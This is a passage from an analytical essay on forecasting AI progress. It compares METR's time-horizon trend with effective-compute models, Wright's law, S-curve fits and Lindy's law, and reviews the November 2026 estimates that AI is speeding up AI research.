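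### Effective compute instead of dates

METR's basic forecast extends the line on its chart, which has release dates on the horizontal axis. This assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep growing as before. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January estimates, gives a reason to doubt that assumption for the recent, faster trend. Developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. While this training used a small part of their computing budgets, they could expand it without increasing those budgets much. Once it uses a sizable part, further growth requires larger budgets, and the post predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027.

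The AI Futures Project tried to model such changes in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published that December. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation C multiplied by software efficiency S. Better algorithms raise S by getting more ability out of the same computation. A commenter who went through the model with its developers summarized the rule for software like this:

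growth of S per year = S^(1−β) × R

R is research effort. It depends on how well researchers choose their experiments and on how many they can run, which takes both programming labor and computation. The constant β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Solving the equation shows that once S is far above its starting level, S^β is roughly proportional to cumulative research effort. With β = 2, doubling efficiency takes four times as much cumulative effort. This has the same form as Wright's law, with research effort in place of units made. The post does not cite Nagy, though one of its commenters does.

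The model uses time horizons in only one place. The developers estimate how much effective compute the leading AI models had at each past date, and use this to convert METR's trend in time horizons by date into a trend by effective compute. They extend the new trend to the time horizon that they guess an AI would need to do all the programming at a company developing AGI, which gives the effective compute required. Then they simulate how soon the leading company will have that much.

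The forecast date moves later if investment, chip production, energy or hiring falls behind, and earlier if AI speeds up the research. When the developers revised an older model, they assumed slower growth in the leading company's computation and staff. By their estimate, that change alone moved the forecast for the automation of programming back by about a year, whereas a forecast based on a calendar trend would not have changed. But past data do little to support the conversion from dates to effective compute, because the two rose together. The post also warns that many of the model's other numbers are intuitive guesses.

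More recent evidence suggests that AI progress may now be faster than the calendar trend predicts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. If so, AI systems are adding to research effort, and a model based on effort should forecast better than one that extends the past trend over time. But the cause is less certain than the speedup. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was behind it.

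### The argument over semiconductors

The most direct use of Nagy's work in this dispute appears in the comments under the AI Futures post. One commenter thought that effective compute was slightly the wrong horizontal axis. The commenter thought METR's trend would break if investment collapsed or AI greatly accelerated research. Until then, they expected a straight line plotted against time to forecast better than a model that tried to account for gradual changes in investment.

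The commenter cited the history of computer chips, arguing that someone in 1990 who used investment instead of the date to make predictions would have forecast badly. The commenter also offered a chart, made by the AI model Claude, in which Moore's law held less well when plotted against the industry's revenue and investment than against the date.

Another commenter replied by citing Nagy's 2013 study, which found that Wright's law did slightly better across 62 technologies. The commenter therefore preferred Wright's law for new fields, but admitted not knowing what the study had found for semiconductors. Such a small advantage is a weak reason for that preference.

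The defender of the calendar explanation then tried cumulative investment, which is closer to the measure Wright's law uses. The fit improved a lot, but the calendar date still fit slightly better. Delaying the effect of investment by three years made no important difference.

This test stopped at 2010, about when the original Moore's law ended. The commenter expected cumulative investment to fit better than time after that date, but only because companies had cut back in response to slowing progress. This is a fair objection to using the later years, and the same problem of reverse causality led Lafond and his colleagues to study wartime factories. But leaving those years out also removes a period when investment stopped tracking time. Growth was mostly steady in the remaining years, and Sahal's identity predicts that the two fits will be similar under steady growth. A small difference between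 them on an informal chart of one industry is therefore weak evidence about causes.

Another person in the thread asked why a moderate change in investment should not bend a trend that a massive change would break. The answer was a guess that progress depends heavily on steps that must happen one after another, which more money cannot speed up much, and that other influences roughly cancel out unless they are very large. This might explain why straight-line trends over time have often held, but it gives no way to predict how large a change in investment would break one.

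Applying Wright's law to AI also requires choosing what to count, since AI has no unit as obvious as Wright's airplanes. The commenter who cited Nagy wondered whether to use total hours of GPU time or total use of AI models, adjusted for quality. Each measure has grown at its own rate and would give its own value of w, so the forecasts would differ as soon as one measure slowed and another did not.

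### Three different curves

Another commenter thought the two sides were partly discussing different things. Chips have a classic experience curve, but time horizons seemed to this commenter to fall under scaling laws, which relate an AI model's performance to the resources used to build it.

| Curve | Vertical axis | Horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|
| Experience curve | Cost of one unit | All units made so far |
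| Scaling law | A model's prediction error | Computation used to train that model |
| METR's trend | Length of tasks that a model completes half the time | The model's release date |

Experience curves and scaling laws are easy to confuse because both are usually straight lines on logarithmic axes. A scaling law is plotted against the computation used in a single training run, while an experience curve is plotted against everything an industry has ever made. A developer can separate the effect of computation from that of time by training a small model and a large one in the same month and comparing their errors, but nobody can run such an experiment on the history of an industry.

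To get from a scaling law to METR's trend, a forecaster also has to know how much a given drop in error lengthens the tasks a model can do, and how fast training computation will grow and algorithms will improve. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives a rough shortcut in its title. Under that rule, task length doubles whenever training computation grows 2.7-fold. If computation grew fourfold a year, task length would double about every nine months, and progress would seem to follow the calendar. If computation then only doubled each year, the doubling time would lengthen to about 17 months. Newer models also have better algorithms, so a rule drawn from comparing successive models may overstate the effect of computation.

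### The price of AI at a fixed level of ability

The closest match to Nagy's data would be the price, year by year, of getting an AI model to do the same job equally well. A commenter on the AI Futures post said that the price of a fixed level of ability falls by about 90% a year. The developers agreed that once AI can do something at great expense, the cost reliably drops very fast, and they used Epoch AI's data on these price drops in their model.

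Prices for the newest abilities can rise at the same time. The commenter was spending over $1,000 on AI, and cited the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that some models already cost nearly as much per hour as people. If prices kept falling by 90% a year, a system that could do a job in 2028 at 100 times an affordable price would become affordable in 2030. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a job may therefore be years earlier than forecasts of when people will pay to use it for that job.

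AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. To test whether these prices follow Wright's law, the commenter who distinguished experience curves from scaling laws suggested plotting cost per token against the total number of tokens served. Prices seemed superficially to fit an experience curve, but the commenter knew of no definitive public data.

The slope of the curve depends on growth in cumulative use as well as the fall in price. If cumulative use grows tenfold in a year while price falls tenfold, w is 1. If use grows a hundredfold with the same fall in price, w is 0.5. The chart would also have to hold ability constant, since a token from a 2026 model can be worth far more than one from 2023. It would have to allow for profit margins too, because companies publish their prices but rarely their costs. By Sahal's identity, even a perfectly straight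 line would not show that use drives prices down. Useful data would come from a period when use suddenly surged or stalled for reasons unrelated to price, as orders for armored cars did in 1944.

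## Can past data show whether AI progress will continue, speed up or level off?

Anyone who extends a trend needs to know how wrong the result is likely to be. Nagy's 2013 team estimated this from the errors of their hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond derived it from a model of how costs move, in which the logarithm of cost, y, changes each year by a steady drift μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

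Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, so shocks accumulate. In the 2013 study's formulas, cost instead keeps returning to a fixed trend line.

Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years from the latest cost. If shocks have variance K², the new ones add K²τ to the variance of the forecast error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with variance K²/m, and over τ years that adds K²τ²/m. The total is:

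variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With five years of data (m = 5), the variance is 1.2K² for a forecast one year ahead and 30K² for one ten years ahead. The variance is 25 times as large, so the typical logarithmic error, which is its square root, is five times as large. Once the forecast horizon τ exceeds m, uncertainty about the slope adds more to the variance than new shocks do. AI forecasts often look further ahead than their data goes back, because METR's record begins in 2019 and its faster trend only in about 2024.

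Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 6,391 hindcasts that reached up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but squared errors were about twice the predicted size because years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another. A version that allowed for this correlation fit well, though they had chosen the correlation's strength to match the errors. Forecasts also improved with longer records, as they should if drift stays roughly constant. This held up to the longest records tested, which had 35 yearly changes, though only five technologies had that much data.

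Technologies that improved quickly were harder to forecast. K, the size of the shocks, rose by about 0.76 for each unit of improvement rate. Because the shocks were roughly proportional to the trend, errors in dates depend little on how fast a technology improves. With m = 5, a forecast that costs will reach some level in ten years would typically be off by about four years, or six after allowing for the correlation. If AI behaves like these technologies, its speed doesn't make the date of a milestone easier to predict.

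### The solar forecast

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues made one forecast of future costs, using Moore's law and solar costs up to 2009. They predicted that electricity from home-sized solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 (range 3 to 12 cents) and 2 cents in 2030 (range 0.4 to 11 cents). Like the study's other error figures, these ranges are not confidence limits, so a cost somewhat outside them would not refute the method.

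The usual headline figures for solar power are a poor check on the residential forecast because they describe large solar farms. Nagy and his colleagues put the cost of industrial-scale solar at about two thirds of the residential cost, so the equivalent forecast for 2020 is about 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. A solar farm producing at 6 cents that year would match the residential forecast, but its cost would be 50% above the comparable one. The check also has to adjust for inflation and exclude the cost of storage. Even then, it tests only one forecast, and the thousands of hindcasts are much stronger evidence of how well the method works.

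### The case for an upward bend

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes an argument that time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. If an AI someday outperforms people at tasks of every length, there may be no length at which it fails half the time, which would make its 50% horizon infinite. An exponential trend is finite at every date, so it could never reach that point.

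For example, if the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. With a constant doubling time of four months, only ten doublings fit into the same period, a gain of about a thousandfold. The accelerating curve is a hyperbola like the one Nagy's team fitted to information technology in 2011.

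The argument assumes that AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, so it isn't evidence that this will happen. It also gives no date for the start of the bend. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and that forecasts differ vastly as a result. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because the resulting forecast depends less on that assumption.

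The shape of the curve also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If an AI's underlying ability improved at a constant rate, its time horizon would grow quickly over the first range and then seem to slow down.

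### The case for leveling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, rises fastest at its inflection point, then levels off below a ceiling. They fitted one to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and put the inflection point at June 6, 2025.

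The S-curve they used has its inflection at exactly half the ceiling. Leading models had horizons of about two hours in mid-2025, so the ceiling was only about four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in their data, had reached 5.3 hours by METR's estimate. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes margins of error for these estimates that are often a factor of two in either direction, but half of 12 hours is still well above the ceiling.

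The S-curve had seemed to fit better because its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimize errors in the horizon itself, while METR had minimized errors in its logarithm. Errors in the horizon are largest for the newest models, so the early models barely affect the fit. The S-curve also has an extra constant, and neither curve was tested on data held back from the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair for these reasons.

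Their other model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for reasoning, the newer practice of training models to work through problems step by step. The inflection points are November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model is harder to dismiss because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so the strong results of early 2026 are not evidence against it.

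Evidence from after July is limited, but it doesn't show a plateau. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially in METR's November data. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would keep growth going. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves grows rapidly until the last curve passes its inflection point. Their model therefore can't be used to forecast a plateau unless someone knows that no further breakthrough is coming, a question they left to others. They also considered continued exponential growth plausible, and mainly wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

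A bit of algebra shows why the early part of an S-curve reveals so little about its ceiling. With growth measured in suitable units of time, x, the height of the curve as a fraction f of its ceiling is:

f = e^x / (1 + e^x) = e^x × (1 − f)

A logistic S-curve is below the exponential it started on by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached. The gap is 10% at a tenth of the ceiling and 50%, or a factor of two, at the inflection point. A factor of two is about as large as METR's margin of error for a single model. Data from several models together can reveal a smaller gap, but a forecaster who looks for the ceiling long before the inflection point is mostly fitting noise.

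### How long do trends last?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the S-curve paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), published on Astral Codex Ten. He agreed that every exponential eventually flattens, but argued that this need not happen just when someone analyzes it. For instance, forecasters had repeatedly expected growth in solar installations to level off, but it continued.

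Alexander thought that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand its cause. Failing that, he recommended Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dated the current era of AI to 2019, which made it seven years old, and calculated a 22% chance that the trend would end within two years.

The figure follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. If it ends within two years, its total life is less than nine years, and more than 7/9 of it is already over. A random point falls in the last 2/9 of a life 2/9 of the time, or 22%. More generally, a trend of age a has this chance of ending within x years:

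chance = x / (a + x)

The chance reaches one half when x equals a, so the median remaining life is seven years. Alexander called seven years the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

The result depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander's own version of the rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape. *METR Time Horizons* points out that progress on a separate index combining many AI tests became about twice as fast in early 2024. Counting from then makes the trend only about two years old.

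| Assumed start | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019, Alexander's main assumption | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when progress sped up | 2 years | 50% |

A trend can also end by speeding up, so none of these figures is the chance that AI progress will level off.

The assumption of a random viewing point is also doubtful, because people study a trend when it becomes striking, and often when they see a reason for it to change. The rule also fails where there is a known limit. A car that has driven 100 meters will not drive another 100 if there is a wall ten meters ahead. Trends in Farmer and Lafond's data sometimes broke, but not often or severely enough to make forecasts useless. That is a reason to expect some persistence, but it doesn't justify putting the chance of a break at 22%.

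### Other objections to extrapolating

The hindcasts gave useful forecasts for dozens of technologies without any information about what drove each one, which is a good reply to some skeptics who regard a trend without a known cause as no evidence at all. Knowing more about causes does not guarantee better forecasts. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. But the success of the hindcasts is evidence about AI only if AI progress resembles those cost trends.

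The resemblance is questionable because the cost of a fixed product differs from the ability to do new things. Farmer and Lafond had a milder version of this problem, since televisions improved greatly while their data tracked only the price. They argued that better units of measurement would probably make their forecasts more accurate. AI is a harder case because success on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November tests, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and AI models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

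Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from AI test scores with data on work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work may be following the same trend with a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the delay seems to be getting longer. Four months is a short period, and the two measures use different tasks, but the gap still matters for forecasts of AI's effect on real work.

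Another objection is that long-lived technologies count for too much in the historical data. The number of hindcasts from a record rises roughly with the square of its length. American milk, with 79 years of prices, accounts for about a fifth of Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts. They replied that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much.

Equal weighting cannot correct for how the technologies were chosen, however. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They wanted to study improving technologies, but a forecaster at the start of a trend can't know which will improve. AI forecasters have a similar problem, since they chose to study AI after it had begun to improve quickly.

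Finally, a test stops being informative once AI solves nearly all of its tasks. As of March 2026, METR had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Steady progress can look like a plateau when a test is nearly solved, so flat scores on an old test are weak evidence that AI has stopped improving. METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. These extend the range METR can measure, but the results are harder to compare with earlier ones.

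One critic of METR-based forecasts has since reconsidered. The 2025 LessWrong post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objected that the trend had few data points and mixed basic language models with reasoning models, a distinction Ge and colleagues later built into their S-curves. It also argued that if AI were already speeding up research, the effect should be part of METR's trend. In 2026 the author added, "It looks like I was wrong!" The author didn't explain in the note which objection had failed or why, and some of them still seem reasonable. But the author had written that they would have reason to change their mind if METR's results held up, and the trend did continue.

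### The November 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply in November 2026, mainly because of evidence about AI research itself. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and examining internal data, and estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

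Lifland and colleagues combined this with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, and calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure, 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. At the ends of METR's plausible range, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had estimated a less than 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

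Lifland and his colleagues checked the date in several ways. Simple extrapolations of recent progress gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. In the runs of their model where AI had produced a 1.7-fold speedup by November 2026, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the date later. Such a speedup was so unlikely in the model that this method relies on a small and unusual group of runs. They looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

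Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario they had helped write in 2025. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August the group estimated 70% to 90%. Progress was therefore somewhat slower than forecast, although METR now estimates that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

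The evidence for the speedup is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The main public evidence is a trend in test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

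dprkay (2026) suggested in *dprkay's Shortform* that Anthropic's scores jumped once when it introduced its larger Mythos models and then grew 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration fits the public scores quite well. If so, part of the past year's gain came from a one-time increase in model size, and a forecast that extends the year's full rate through 2027 will overestimate progress.
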